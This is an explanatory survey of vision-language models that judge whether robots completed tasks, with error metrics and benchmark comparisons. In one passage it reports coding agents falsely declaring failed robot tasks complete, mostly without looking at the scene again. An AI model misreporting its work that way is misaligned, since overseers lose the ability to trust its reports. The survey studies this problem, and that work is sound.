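# Vision-language success detectors that accept plausible but wrong end states in robot tasks

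## What does a vision-language success detector do, and when is it too lenient?

A success detector is a model that takes an instruction and a recording of a robot's attempt and judges whether the robot did the task. Most recent detectors are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video together with text and answer in text. They are needed because one robot-learning experiment can produce thousands of attempts, which must be sorted into successes and failures. In a simulator, a few lines of code can check whether a block's coordinates lie inside a box. On a real workbench those coordinates are not available, so either a person or a model has to review the recordings.

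Detectors make both false rejections, where they judge a successful attempt a failure, and false acceptances, where they judge a failed attempt a success. False acceptances often happen because the final scene looks much like the one the instruction describes. A detector is lenient when most of its errors are false acceptances.

### From recording to verdict

The set-up goes back to *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023), which treated success detection as visual question answering, or answering a written question about an image or video. Each example consists of a short clip, a question built from a template ("Did the robot successfully …?", with the task filled in) and a yes-or-no answer. People watched whole attempts and marked the frame at which the task was first complete, with disagreements settled by majority vote. The researchers then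 cut each recording into clips of about seven seconds, kept eight frames from each, and labelled a clip "yes" if it ended with the task complete. They fine-tuned Flamingo, a three-billion-parameter vision-language model from DeepMind, on these examples, updating the layers that process images and leaving the language layers frozen.

The researchers tested the fine-tuned Flamingo detector in three settings. In a simulated playroom, where software agents carry out requests such as fetching a book, it reached about 83% balanced accuracy on new episodes of familiar tasks (guessing scores 50% on this measure) and 59% on tasks absent from its training. A purpose-built detector scored 50% on those new tasks. In the second setting, a real robot arm put gears onto pegs inside a basket or took them off. The purpose-built detectors scored 97% to 99% there, compared with Flamingo's 82% to 96%. When the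 researchers switched to another camera, three of the six purpose-built detectors dropped to near chance, while Flamingo stayed above 75% on every task. The third setting was first-person video of people doing everyday chores, where Flamingo did poorly on unseen clips, scoring 62% compared with 99% on the training clips. Without fine-tuning, Flamingo was at chance in both the playroom and the chore videos. *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection* (Luo, 2024), a small follow-up with another fine-tuned VLM, reported less encouraging results than the gear tests. Its detector handled rewording but struggled to transfer between environments.

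The detector judges individual clips, so how lenient it is on a whole attempt also depends on the rule for combining those judgments. For the gears, Du and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the detector judged the first clip a failure and the last clip a success. The purpose-built detectors followed the same rule, using the first and last frames instead of clips. The condition on the first clip screens out attempts that began with the gear already in place. In the playroom, where success can be a passing action, one accepted clip anywhere in the episode was enough. That rule is much looser. If a detector wrongly accepts 5% of the clips in a failed episode, and the errors are independent, an episode of ten clips has a 40% chance of a false acceptance.

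The format has changed little since. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, describes a current open-weight detector that takes the instruction, ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera. The model writes no explanation. At the position of the answer, the software reads off the model's raw scores for two words, *z*₁ for "true" and *z*₀ for "false", and turns them into a probability:

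*p*(success) = exp(*z*₁/*T*) / [exp(*z*₀/*T*) + exp(*z*₁/*T*)]

Chen fitted the constant *T* on validation data and set it to 0.9. The formula here omits two correction terms that are practically zero. If "true" outscores "false" by 2, the probability of success is about 0.90, and anything above 0.5 counts as a success. In one pair of recordings, the detector gave a probability of 0.995 to a ring that ended up on its peg and 0.022 to a failed attempt at the same task. Other detectors write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The detector in *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) first compares and describes images from before and after each step of a task.

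None of this needs access to the robot's control software, so one detector can in principle judge any robot.

### What people do with the verdict

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) lists four uses for these verdicts, all involving a policy, the program or network that chooses the robot's actions. A verdict can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that the policy learns to do more of whatever the detector accepts. It can filter data, so that accepted attempts go into the training set. It can grade policies, with the share of accepted attempts standing in for the success rate. During operation, it can signal the robot to stop, move on or try again. Pacaud and colleagues use their detector in this last way, with a failure verdict triggering a new plan or a repeat of the step. In all four uses, the verdict is usually treated as ground truth, so false acceptances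 directly affect training and evaluation.

Sometimes the model that controls the robot also decides when the job is done. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, operate simulated robot arms, and recorded how often each agent declared the task complete. Claude Code ended 82% of its failed episodes by declaring the task complete, and Codex ended 71% of its failed episodes that way. For 23 of the 30 tasks, the researchers later showed a fresh judge the final frames, which the agents had already received. The judge recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. The agents had made most of their claims without looking at the scene again. An agent that grades its own work is a harder case than a separate detector, but the result shows that a model can have evidence of failure and not use it.

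### Three kinds of doubtful "yes"

Take the instruction "put the toy in the drawer" and four end states, that is, four arrangements of the scene when the attempt stops.

| End state | What fits the instruction | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inside | The toy rests in the drawer and the gripper has let go | Nothing |
| At the mouth | The right toy touches the right drawer | The toy lies on the front edge, partly outside |
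| Held above | The right toy is over the open drawer | The gripper has not let go |
| On the table | At most, the robot picked up the right toy | The toy never reached the drawer |

Nearly any usable detector should accept the toy inside the drawer and reject the toy on the table. The two rows between them show whether a detector is too lenient. Not every "yes" in those rows is a mistake, though, and it helps to distinguish three situations that look the same in an error count.

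**The instruction allows the outcome.** Suppose the toy lies across the drawer's front edge, mostly inside. Many people would call that "in the drawer", but someone who wants to shut the drawer would not. Looking more carefully cannot settle the question, because the instruction doesn't specify whether this position counts. A "yes" is wrong only if someone has decided that it doesn't. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets a rule for a humanoid robot that collects clothes in a basket. A garment draped over the rim counts as long as the basket supports it, but a garment that hangs above the basket or that the hand still supports does not. Applied to the drawer, the same rule would probably pass the toy on the front edge and would certainly fail a toy held above the drawer.

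A success detector also needs a rule for when the task must be complete. Chen asks whether it is complete at the end of the attempt. Zhang and colleagues prompt their video judge to count a success once the completed state appears, even if the robot undoes it afterwards. A robot that drops the toy into the drawer and then drags it out again therefore fails by Chen's standard but succeeds by Zhang's. Human raters also disagree with one another about success, which limited them to only about 88% balanced accuracy in the playroom of Du and colleagues.

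**The instruction rules out the outcome, but the scene looks close to success.** The toy held above the drawer is an example. Putting something in a drawer includes letting go of it, so "yes" is wrong on any sensible reading of the instruction. An end state that meets most of the instruction but breaks at least one requirement is a near miss. The toy at the drawer's mouth is also a near miss if someone has decided that "in" means fully inside.

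Navasardyan and colleagues found this case when they read the reasoning of Gemma-4-31B-it, the strongest open-weight model in their comparison. The robot had left a toy at the mouth of a drawer, and the source dataset labelled the attempt a failure. The model's reasoning includes the question "Is it in the drawer or just at the drawer?" but no answer, and it ends with a verdict of success. The researchers inspected a small share of the errors by hand, without a fixed protocol, so the example shows that the error happens but gives little evidence of how often.

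**A recording may not show whether the robot succeeded.** The gripper may hide the drawer in the last frame, or the recording may stop while the toy is in the air. A wrist camera can miss the object or the target, and a sample of ten frames can skip the moment when something slipped. Such ambiguity is common outside the laboratory. Chen had one person label 200 clips from public robot datasets, and 65 were too ambiguous to judge.

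The right answer to such a clip is "cannot tell". Zhang and colleagues give their judge that option, called "unjudgeable", but many detectors can only answer yes or no. A confident "yes", or a success probability of 0.99, is an error here even if the toy did land in the drawer, because nothing in the frames supports it. In the cases that Navasardyan and colleagues inspected, the camera angle or a vaguely stated goal left the outcome in doubt, and the model labelled it a success.

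A case can still be decidable when one view is misleading, though. In another of their examples, a bunch of grapes appeared to be between the gripper's jaws in one camera view, but two other views showed it still on the table. The model predicted success despite having all three views, so this case belongs with the near misses, where the images contain enough evidence to identify the failure.

A "yes" is the detector's error if the end state is a near miss or the footage can't support that answer. If the instruction allows the end state, it is up to whoever wrote the instruction to decide whether that end state should count. The obvious place to settle this is a written success criterion, which states what must be visible for the task to count as done.

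Benchmarks mostly avoid the problem by excluding doubtful attempts. Chen computes accuracy on only the 135 clear clips. Navasardyan and colleagues drop attempts graded as "suboptimal" or as partial progress in their sources, as well as clips that scored four out of five. These exclusions make the labels more trustworthy, but they probably also remove many of the end states that a lenient detector would wrongly accept, so published scores may somewhat overstate detectors' accuracy.

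### Counting the errors

Suppose a robot tries the drawer task 100 times, with a fixed definition of "in." It succeeds 60 times and fails 40. The detector accepts 57 of the successes and 20 of the failures.

| | Detector accepts | Detector rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt succeeded | 57 | 3 (false rejections) | 60 |
| Attempt failed | 20 (false acceptances) | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

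Four measures follow from these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are right | (57 + 20) / 100 | 77% |
| Success recall | Share of successes that the detector accepts | 57 / 60 | 95% |
| Failure recall | Share of failures that the detector rejects | 20 / 40 | 50% |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of the two recalls | (95% + 50%) / 2 | 72.5% |

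This detector is 77% accurate, but it does no better than chance on the failed attempts, and 20 of its 23 errors are false acceptances. Using its acceptances to estimate the robot's success rate would give 77%, when the true rate is 60%. (This estimate matches the accuracy only by coincidence.) A strict detector that accepts only 37 of the 60 successes and none of the failures would also be 77% accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether a detector is too lenient or too strict.

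Accuracy also depends on the share of attempts that succeed. If the lenient detector judges a better robot, one that succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts, its accuracy rises to 90.5%, although its failure recall is still 50%. With a robot that succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, its accuracy falls to 54.5%. Its balanced accuracy is 72.5% in every case. A detector that accepts everything would have 90% accuracy on the better robot, but its balanced accuracy would be 50% on any robot. Du and colleagues and Navasardyan and colleagues report balanced accuracy for this reason, but several papers that introduce new detectors report plain accuracy.

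The distortion also appears in published results, here for a detector that is far too strict. RoboFAC-7B, a VLM fine-tuned to find robot failures, has a reported accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which four attempts in five are failures. Navasardyan and colleagues ran it on 30 failures and 30 successes from the same source. It rejected all the failures and 28 of the successes, for a balanced accuracy of 53%. When they applied those recalls to the original mix of attempts, they got 81.1%, close to the published figure. Rejecting every attempt without looking at it would have scored 79.7%.

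Balanced accuracy does not show which way a detector errs, because it averages the recalls on successes and failures. Swapping the two recalls in the worked example would turn a lenient detector into a strict one with the same 72.5%, so readers need both recalls to identify leniency. Pacaud and colleagues report both for the execution of robot tasks. Their detector recognises 91% of successes and 76% of failures, a moderate tilt towards acceptance. It catches 61% of failures in which an object is left in the wrong place or state, the class that includes the toy at the mouth. They call a success flagged as a failure a "false positive", because their aim is to detect failure. Papers that aim to detect success use the same term for the opposite error, so readers who compare them need to check which is meant.

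A detector that outputs a score can also be measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. AUROC does not depend on the threshold for a "yes", so a detector can rank perfectly and still be very lenient. For example, if only the toy inside the drawer is a success, and the detector scores it 0.97, the toy at the mouth 0.90, the toy held above 0.70 and the toy on the table 0.05, the AUROC is 1.0, but a threshold of 0.5 accepts two of the three failures. A poorly placed threshold may also explain one of Chen's results. On robots and laboratories outside Chen's own training data, Robometer-4B, a reward model (a model whose scores are used to train a policy), had an AUROC of 0.82 but a balanced accuracy of only 60% at the 0.5 threshold. Its scores contained much more information than its verdicts, but these two numbers alone do not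 show whether the threshold made it too lenient or too strict.

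## How often do current detectors accept attempts that failed?

Most current detectors accept failures more often than they reject successes. Some accept fewer than one failure in ten, others accept most failures, and a few reject nearly every attempt. The evidence for robot tasks is limited because most papers report only accuracy or balanced accuracy, which don't show how often a detector accepts failures. The largest sets of results that report recall separately for successes and failures come from software agents that operate websites and desktop programs.

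### The widest robot test

FailBench, by Navasardyan and colleagues, contains 2,197 attempts, of which 1,176 failed and 1,021 succeeded. The attempts come from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two in simulation. The researchers screened about 30 datasets and kept those that showed a robot carrying a task to completion, came with an outcome label, and added a robot, a family of tasks or a type of failure that the collection lacked. The tasks include picking, stacking, household chores and assembly, all done by arms with two-jaw grippers.

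Earlier benchmarks mostly draw on a single collection effort, and many contain deliberate failures. A detector can then score well by recognising how the failures were made. In FailBench, three-quarters of the failures were unintended and occurred while a policy or a human operator was attempting the task. For most of the rest, a person staged the failure or the dataset's makers created it afterwards, for example by editing the recording of a successful attempt.

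The labels come from the original datasets, so labeling standards differ. In some datasets a person beside the robot recorded the outcome, while in the simulated ones a program checked it. RH20T, a large collection of human-operated robot recordings, has quality ratings from 0 to 9, and Navasardyan and colleagues counted 0 and 1 as failures and everything else as success. They inspected about a quarter of the benchmark by hand and replaced any attempt whose label looked wrong or ambiguous. The rest probably still contains some wrong labels, which would slightly lower every detector's score.

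The test covered 13 detectors: six general-purpose VLMs, two models trained for robot work in general, and five built specifically to detect robot failures. Each detector used its developers' prompt and settings where these existed, and received either the video or 32 evenly spaced frames. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had a mean balanced accuracy of 77%, or roughly one wrong verdict in four. Gemma-4-31B-it came next with 75%. All five purpose-built detectors scored below every general-purpose VLM except the smallest.

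Scores varied widely between sources, which the averages don't show. Gemma-4-31B-it reached 95% on one set of 60 clips, but no detector exceeded 60% on REASSEMBLE, a set of assembly tasks in which success often depends on whether two parts touch. The detectors also tended to make mistakes on different attempts. In an average pair, both detectors were wrong on only 28% of the attempts that at least one got wrong. Even so, a majority vote among the three strongest detectors scored only 78%, compared with 76% for the best of them alone.

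### Which way the robot detectors err

REFLECT, one of the sources in FailBench, consists of 30 scripted kitchen episodes in which a real robot arm fails, so the share that a detector accepts is a direct measure of its leniency. In the main results, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 40% of the failures and accepted the other 18. In a later experiment on image cropping, the same model was given the same episodes uncropped. It recognised 57% of the failures and accepted 13.

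Navasardyan and colleagues do not explain the gap. It may come from a difference in settings, since they used recommended settings for the main results and made the later runs as deterministic as possible. With only 30 episodes, five changed verdicts move the result by 17 percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals for the two figures are about 25% to 58% and 39% to 73%, so the rate can only be estimated as roughly half.

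REFLECT scores also don't show whether a detector can tell success from failure or simply answers "failure" every time. RoboFAC-7B almost always answers "failure" and has a perfect score on REFLECT. FailBench's tables do not list both recalls for the whole benchmark, but its other figures allow a rough estimate.

RoboFAC-7B's balanced accuracy over all attempts pooled together is 52%. If it recognises practically every failure, it must accept only about 4% of successes, so its errors are about 980 of the 1,021 successful attempts. Navasardyan and colleagues also report how much each pair of detectors' errors overlap. Suppose another detector makes *a* false rejections and *b* false acceptances. Nearly all of its false rejections will be among RoboFAC-7B's 980, and none of its false acceptances will be, which gives two equations:

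overlap with RoboFAC-7B = *a* / (980 + *b*)

pooled balanced accuracy = 1 − ½ (*a*/1,021 + *b*/1,176)

For Gemini 3 Flash, the overlap is 0.11 and the pooled balanced accuracy is 0.74. These imply about 155 false rejections and 430 false acceptances, or a success recall of 85% and a failure recall of 63%. The same calculation for the other detectors produces the last two columns below. Because the inputs are rounded, the results could be off by a few points.

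| Detector | Mean balanced accuracy | Failure recall on REFLECT | Estimated failure recall, all attempts | Estimated success recall, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77% | 40% | 63% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 75% | 73% | 84% | 68% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69% | 57% | 59% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 53% | 67% | 67% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65% | 33% | 50% | 80% |
| Guardian | 63% | 30% | 32% | 90% |
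| RoboReward-8B | 62% | 0% | 81% | 37% |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | 61% | 20% | 34% | 90% |
| ViFailback-8B | 59% | 67% | 95% | 17% |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | 54% | 7% | 19% | 87% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 53% | 23% | 14% | 92% |
| RoboFAC-7B | 51% | 100% | about 100% | about 4% |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 50% | 73% | 58% | 42% |

Seven of the 13 detectors clearly lean towards acceptance, five lean towards rejection, and GPT-4o errs about equally in both directions. A detector's failure recall can fall sharply from one test to another. Guardian recognised 76% of execution failures in its developers' own tests but only about a third here, while its recall on successes barely changed.

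Gemma-4-31B-it accepted an attempt that left the toy at the drawer's opening, but over the whole benchmark it seems to reject successes about twice as often as it accepts failures. The wrongly accepted failures that Navasardyan and colleagues found by hand may therefore not be typical of its errors.

### Detectors that reject almost everything

RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B, both trained on robot failures, output "failure" almost regardless of what the video shows. Their errors overlap by 82%, far more than any other pair's, because both reject most of the successes. ViFailback-8B is less extreme. It accepted ten of the 30 REFLECT failures and reached 83% balanced accuracy on one small source.

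ViFailback's own test set is even more lopsided than RoboFAC-7B's. It has 445 failures and 55 successes, so a detector that always outputs "failure" would be 89% accurate. The general-purpose model ViFailback's developers started from has a published accuracy of 90% on that set, only one point higher.

RoboReward-8B accepted all 30 REFLECT failures, so a developer who tested it only on REFLECT would consider it the most lenient of the 13 detectors. Across the benchmark, however, the estimates suggest that it rejects nearly two-thirds of successes.

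General models can be too strict as well. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot picking objects out of clutter and asked several VLMs to classify videos of its attempts as either success or one of four kinds of failure. Mean accuracy ranged from 28% to 52%, compared with 20% for guessing. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model designed for robots, labelled most of the successful attempts as grasping failures. Choosing among five categories is harder than answering yes or no, so these accuracies are not directly comparable with FailBench's, but labelling a successful attempt as a failure is a false rejection under either scheme.

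*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world, concludes that in studies that report the direction of error, learned judges tend to accept failures. Its clearest example is the vision-language model that monitors runs in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulation platform for two-armed robots. By the survey's reading of the published results, that model accepted 61 of 101 failed runs.

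The survey also describes a judge called Thea, whose errors are all false acceptances. Thea passed 6.7% of failed checkpoints and 13.3% of unfinished ones. Whether these rates are low enough depends on how many failures it has to judge and on what happens after it accepts one.

### Agreement bias in judges of software agents

The next two studies are mostly about software agents, and none of the figures in this part come from robots. They are relevant because their judges do much the same job as a robot success detector. Both are also large enough to compare many models on the same attempts, and they report recall for each model.

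Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, use the term *agreement bias* for a model's tendency to accept an agent's flawed attempt as what the user asked for, even when the prompt gives careful instructions. They measured it on about 1,300 attempts at tasks in VisualWebArena, a set of simulated websites, and OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. Scripts with access to the real state of the website or computer determined whether each attempt had succeeded. They first repaired faults in the VisualWebArena scripts, and the repaired scripts matched human labels 98% of the time on a separate set of attempts.

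Fourteen models labeled each attempt "success", "partial success" or "failure", with partial success counted as failure. All 14 correctly identified a larger share of successes than of failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 94% of successes and caught 55% of failures. GPT-5, the best of the group, accepted 86% and caught 78%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the weakest at catching failures. It caught 34% and so accepted about two in three failed attempts.

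GPT and Qwen models were also lenient towards agents built on other models, so the results don't support the explanation that models accept failures mainly because they favour work done by copies of themselves. The agent's ability seems to matter more. GPT-5 caught 86% of failures on OSWorld, where the agent succeeded at 22% of tasks, but 71% on VisualWebArena, where a stronger agent succeeded at 47%. The two sets contain different tasks, so this comparison alone cannot isolate the effect of the agent's ability, but it fits the study's broader finding that failures by capable agents are harder to catch.

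Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted more failed attempts when it had to choose between success and failure instead of among the three labels. On VisualWebArena, its failure recall fell from 47% to 36%, while its success recall stayed at 90%. On OSWorld, failure recall fell only from 63% to 61%. A model with three labels can call a nearly finished attempt a partial success, which counts as a failure in the scoring, but with two labels it often calls the same attempt a success.

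Andrade and colleagues tried 28 scoring templates. Scales with more than three levels gave no clear further benefit, and the models rarely chose an "uncertain" label even when the evidence was ambiguous. A majority vote over several answers from the same model helped little. On a failed VisualWebArena attempt, a sampled answer was correct only 48% of the time, so repeated sampling often reproduced the same error. Every model caught more failures with the researchers' own method, in which the model describes good performance before it judges the attempt.

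### A second measurement, with human labels

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) tested 27 VLM judges on 1,019 attempts at tasks on websites, Android phones, Ubuntu and Windows. Three people labelled each attempt independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Failures made up 57% of the set. Each judge received the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions.

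Most judges were again lenient. Success recall was higher than failure recall for 23 of the 27, and the averages across all judges were 93% and 77%. About two-thirds of the errors that the researchers classified were acceptances of incomplete tasks. False acceptances outnumbered false rejections by three to one, and by about two to one among the strongest judges.

The recalls that Sun and colleagues report imply that the strictest judge wrongly rejected about 119 successes and accepted about 45 failures, so false acceptances of every kind made up just over a quarter of its errors. This contradicts their statement that accepting incomplete tasks is the leading error of every judge, at no less than 48% of its mistakes. The statement may hold only for the seven judges whose errors they chart. They place GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku in a smaller, strict group.

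The researchers also selected 284 attempts that were difficult to judge, mostly ones the human labellers had disagreed on. Seven in ten of these are failures, many of which resemble completed tasks. The table shows results for six of the judges on the full set and on this subset.

| Judge | Success recall, full set | Failure recall, full set | Success recall, hard subset | Failure recall, hard subset |
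|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 89% | 70% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 88% | 66% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 87% | 48% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 80% | 86% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 69% | 91% | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46% | 99% | 1.5% |

On the hard subset, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 accept more failures and reject more successes. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o still accept most successes but lose most of their ability to spot failures, and Qwen3-VL-30B accepts almost every attempt. Two judges that differ only moderately on ordinary attempts can therefore differ greatly on near misses. The hard subset consists of attempts chosen for their difficulty, so the results in the right-hand columns apply to cases near the boundary of success and should not be read as error rates for everyday use.

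Robot detectors may behave somewhat differently because they usually judge video that comes without the agent's own account of its reasoning and actions. When Sun and colleagues removed the text of that account, the judges' accuracy fell by 7 points on average and nearly 23% of their verdicts changed. Changing the number or choice of screenshots made little difference to accuracy. The judges apparently rely on the agent's account, which may end with a claim of success. GPT-4o's results fit this explanation, since it is very lenient on OSReward but its two estimated recalls on FailBench are about equal. Gemini 3 Flash, however, leans towards acceptance in both settings.

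### What the newest models add

Chen's October 2026 comparison includes much newer models than FailBench does. Each model received four frames from the main camera and returned a probability of success.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, SO-101 robot arms | Balanced accuracy, other robots and laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |
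| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.5% | 74.4% |

Chen's own detector, RoboJev-27B, scored 95.2% and 78.2%, but the comparison is unequal because it received ten frames and sometimes extra camera views. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol also helped label some of RoboJev-27B's training data.

Chen does not report separate success and failure recalls for these models, but their balanced accuracy limits how many failures they could accept. Because success recall cannot exceed 100%, the share of failures accepted can be at most twice the gap between balanced accuracy and 100%. GPT-6 Astra therefore accepts at most 13% of failures on the SO-101 arms and at most 44% on the other robots. For Claude Opus 5.5, the limit on the other robots is 52%. The true rates may be far lower, and the balanced accuracies do not show that these models are lenient.

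The SO-101 recordings come from ArmnetBench, which FailBench also draws on. The best FailBench detector scored 78% on its ArmnetBench sample, about 14 points below the four newer models. Real progress probably explains part of that gap, but the choice of attempts may also contribute, because Navasardyan and colleagues used only the most successful of the seven robot policies, and a good policy's failures are likely harder to spot.

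The other column shows no such jump. Its recordings come from a Robometer collection that also supplied one of FailBench's sources, on which Gemini 3 Flash had already scored 83%. Navasardyan and colleagues removed cases of partial progress and recordings from a moving camera, so their version may well be easier. Even so, the newer models' success on one type of robot does not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

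The published results for Google's latest robotics model also don't show how many failed attempts it accepts. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the July 2026 model had the highest overall accuracy of those tested at detecting success from images and video. On a related test, which asked for the robot's progress in five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%, the model chose the right band 57.4% of the time.

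### Leniency and model strength

Comparisons between related models give the clearest evidence that stronger models accept fewer failures. All but the last pair below come from studies already described. The last comes from *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026), in which Guan, Zhang and colleagues showed VLMs images of a simulated robot arm that had succeeded or failed at stacking a cube or putting it in a tray.

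| Attempts judged | Weaker model: failure recall | Stronger model: failure recall |
|---|---|---|
| Websites and desktop | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: 34% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 55% |
| Websites and desktop | GPT-4.1 mini: 40% | GPT-4.1: 64% |
| Websites and desktop | GPT-5 Nano: 65% | GPT-5: 78% |
| OSReward, full set | Qwen3-VL-30B: 46% | Qwen3-VL-235B: 55% |
| FailBench (estimated) | Qwen3-VL-2B: 14% | Qwen3-VL-8B: 59% |
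| Simulated cube tasks | Qwen3-VL-8B: 78–79% | Qwen3.8-27B: 89–90% |

A model could raise its failure recall by labeling more attempts as failures, but that explains only part of these gains. GPT-5 has higher failure recall than GPT-5 Nano and slightly higher success recall, so it distinguishes better between the two outcomes. Qwen3-VL-8B also has higher failure recall than the 2B version, but its estimated success recall is lower, at 79% compared with 92%.

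A stronger model can still catch fewer failures. On OSReward, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 87% of failures, while the more accurate Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 80%. Haiku caught more because it was stricter, but it also rejected 19% of successes, compared with 2.5% for Sonnet. How often a model accepts failures thus depends on both how well it can tell them from successes and how readily it accepts an attempt when unsure. Stronger models are usually better at telling the two apart, but strictness in unclear cases varies from model to model.

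A low average false acceptance rate can also hide a type of failure that a strong model nearly always misses. Qwen3.8-27B accepted only about 10% of the failures in the two main image sets of Guan and colleagues. They then tested it on images from a low front camera in which the gripper was still holding a cube over the tray, so the task had failed in every case. The model accepted none of 160 cases when the cube was above the tray's rim, but 148 of 160 when the cube was lower and the rim could hide the gap beneath it. Its false acceptance rate for this type of failure could therefore be anywhere from 0% to over 90%, depending on how high the robot held the cube.

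## Which wrong end states get through, and why?

In most published examples of wrongly accepted attempts, the task is nearly done. The object is close to its target, or the gripper has reached the right place, but at least one requirement is unmet. Such examples are harder to explain than to collect, because several causes would lead to the same wrong "yes".

### What detectors have accepted

A typical near miss is an object that stops just short of its target. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, an earlier Google robotics model, score a real robot arm's attempts from 1 (no success) to 5 (all requirements met). One task was to move a toy monkey on top of a yellow towel. The model gave one attempt a 5, although the gripper was still holding the monkey above the towel in the last frame. Under the researchers' labeling rubric, failing to let go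 can count as a minor fault, worth a 4, if the object is otherwise in the right place. The monkey was not yet on the towel, so the attempt deserved a 3 at most. Guardian, a detector developed by Pacaud and colleagues, made a similar error. It identified the correct burner on a stove but did not detect that a pot was above the burner and not below it.

A detector can also report a grip that the robot never had. In the FailBench grape example, the jaws never closed, but the grapes looked gripped from one camera, and Gemma-4-31B-it wrote that they were "now inside the gripper jaws". A single image doesn't record depth, so an object behind the gripper can appear to be between its jaws. Guardian made the same kind of mistake when a robot failed to pick up a plate.

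Detectors sometimes accept an attempt in which the robot makes the right approach but doesn't finish the task. Navasardyan and colleagues found that Gemma-4-31B-it accepted a bolt as inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. The model also passed attempts that could not have succeeded because a bowl was upside down throughout the recording or a knife lay across the opening.

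*D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed attempt to hit the enter key on a keyboard, in which the gripper came close to the key without pressing it. RoboReward and SOLE-R1, two reward models trained on robot data, scored the attempt as a success. The only sign of success in this task is a small change on the screen, which the final frame does not show, so a detector has to use the whole video.

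The strangest errors involve things the video never shows. In one of the REFLECT kitchen episodes, the robot dropped an apple while carrying it to a bowl, about 63 seconds into the recording. The apple does not appear in any later frame, and the bowl stays empty. Gemma-4-31B-it's reasoning included a verification step, which described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl.

Lee and colleagues also found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 described events that did not happen. It gave a 5 to a failed attempt to pull out a drawer, in which the robot never took hold of the handle and the drawer stayed shut. When the researchers asked for a detailed description of the video, the model wrote that the fingers closed around the handle and the arm dragged the box backwards. Its description of the monkey video ended with the gripper lowering the toy onto the towel. The model also made the opposite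 error, giving only a 2 to an attempt that did open the drawer. Its description of that video stopped with the gripper in front of the handle.

These examples don't show how often such errors happen. Navasardyan and colleagues warn that none of the claims in their manual analysis are statistically supported, and Lee and colleagues chose three recordings to illustrate one model's mistakes.

### Which failures are hardest to catch

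Navasardyan and colleagues concluded from the same manual analysis that detectors mostly catch semantic failures, in which the robot handles the wrong object or one of the wrong colour, but mostly miss physical failures, in which it releases an object in the wrong place, closes its gripper on nothing or loses its grip. They had not labelled the benchmark by failure type, so they could not count how many of each type got through.

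Pacaud and colleagues did such a count for Guardian. Guardian judges completed steps, and it can also check a plan before the robot moves, using the instruction, the list of steps and one image of the scene.

| Type of failure | Caught when judging a completed step | Caught when judging a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 85% | 63% |
| Wrong state or placement | 61% | 90% |
| No progress | 96% | – |
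| Inaccurate grasp or push | 89% | – |
| Gripper does not close | 86% | – |
| Contradictory steps | – | 100% |
| Steps in the wrong order | – | 88% |
| Missing step | – | 86% |

Guardian misses wrong placement more often than any other execution failure, and the FailBench detectors often miss it too. This agreement is easy to overlook because Pacaud and colleagues call wrong placement a semantic error, while Navasardyan and colleagues group it with physical errors.

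Guardian catches 85% of wrong objects once the robot has acted, but only 63% in plans, where there is no end state to look at and the detector has to work out which object the instruction means. In one published example, Guardian missed a wrong object because it did not compare the heights of the items on the table. A wrong object is probably easy to catch when it differs from the right one in colour or category, and harder when the detector has to compare several objects.

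Some methods fail to reject even an obviously wrong object. Memmel and colleagues tested TOPReward, which uses the probability that a VLM assigns to the word "True" as the reward. When the task was to put the fruit in a bowl, TOPReward gave a high reward both for picking up a banana and for picking up an ice cream cone.

The main disagreement is about grasping. Guardian caught 86% to 89% of the bad grasps in its developers' tests, but the FailBench analysis suggests that detectors mostly miss such failures. The test data probably explain much of the difference. About 2,000 of the 2,293 completed steps in Guardian's tests come from two collections whose other parts were used to train it. The test tasks were new, but the researchers had produced the failures in the same way as those in the training data. They made the grasping failures in a simulator by altering the robot's movements, and some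 of the "no progress" failures by replacing the "after" image with a copy of the "before" image. Guardian's much lower failure recall on FailBench suggests that its high figures for grasping may not hold for other robots.

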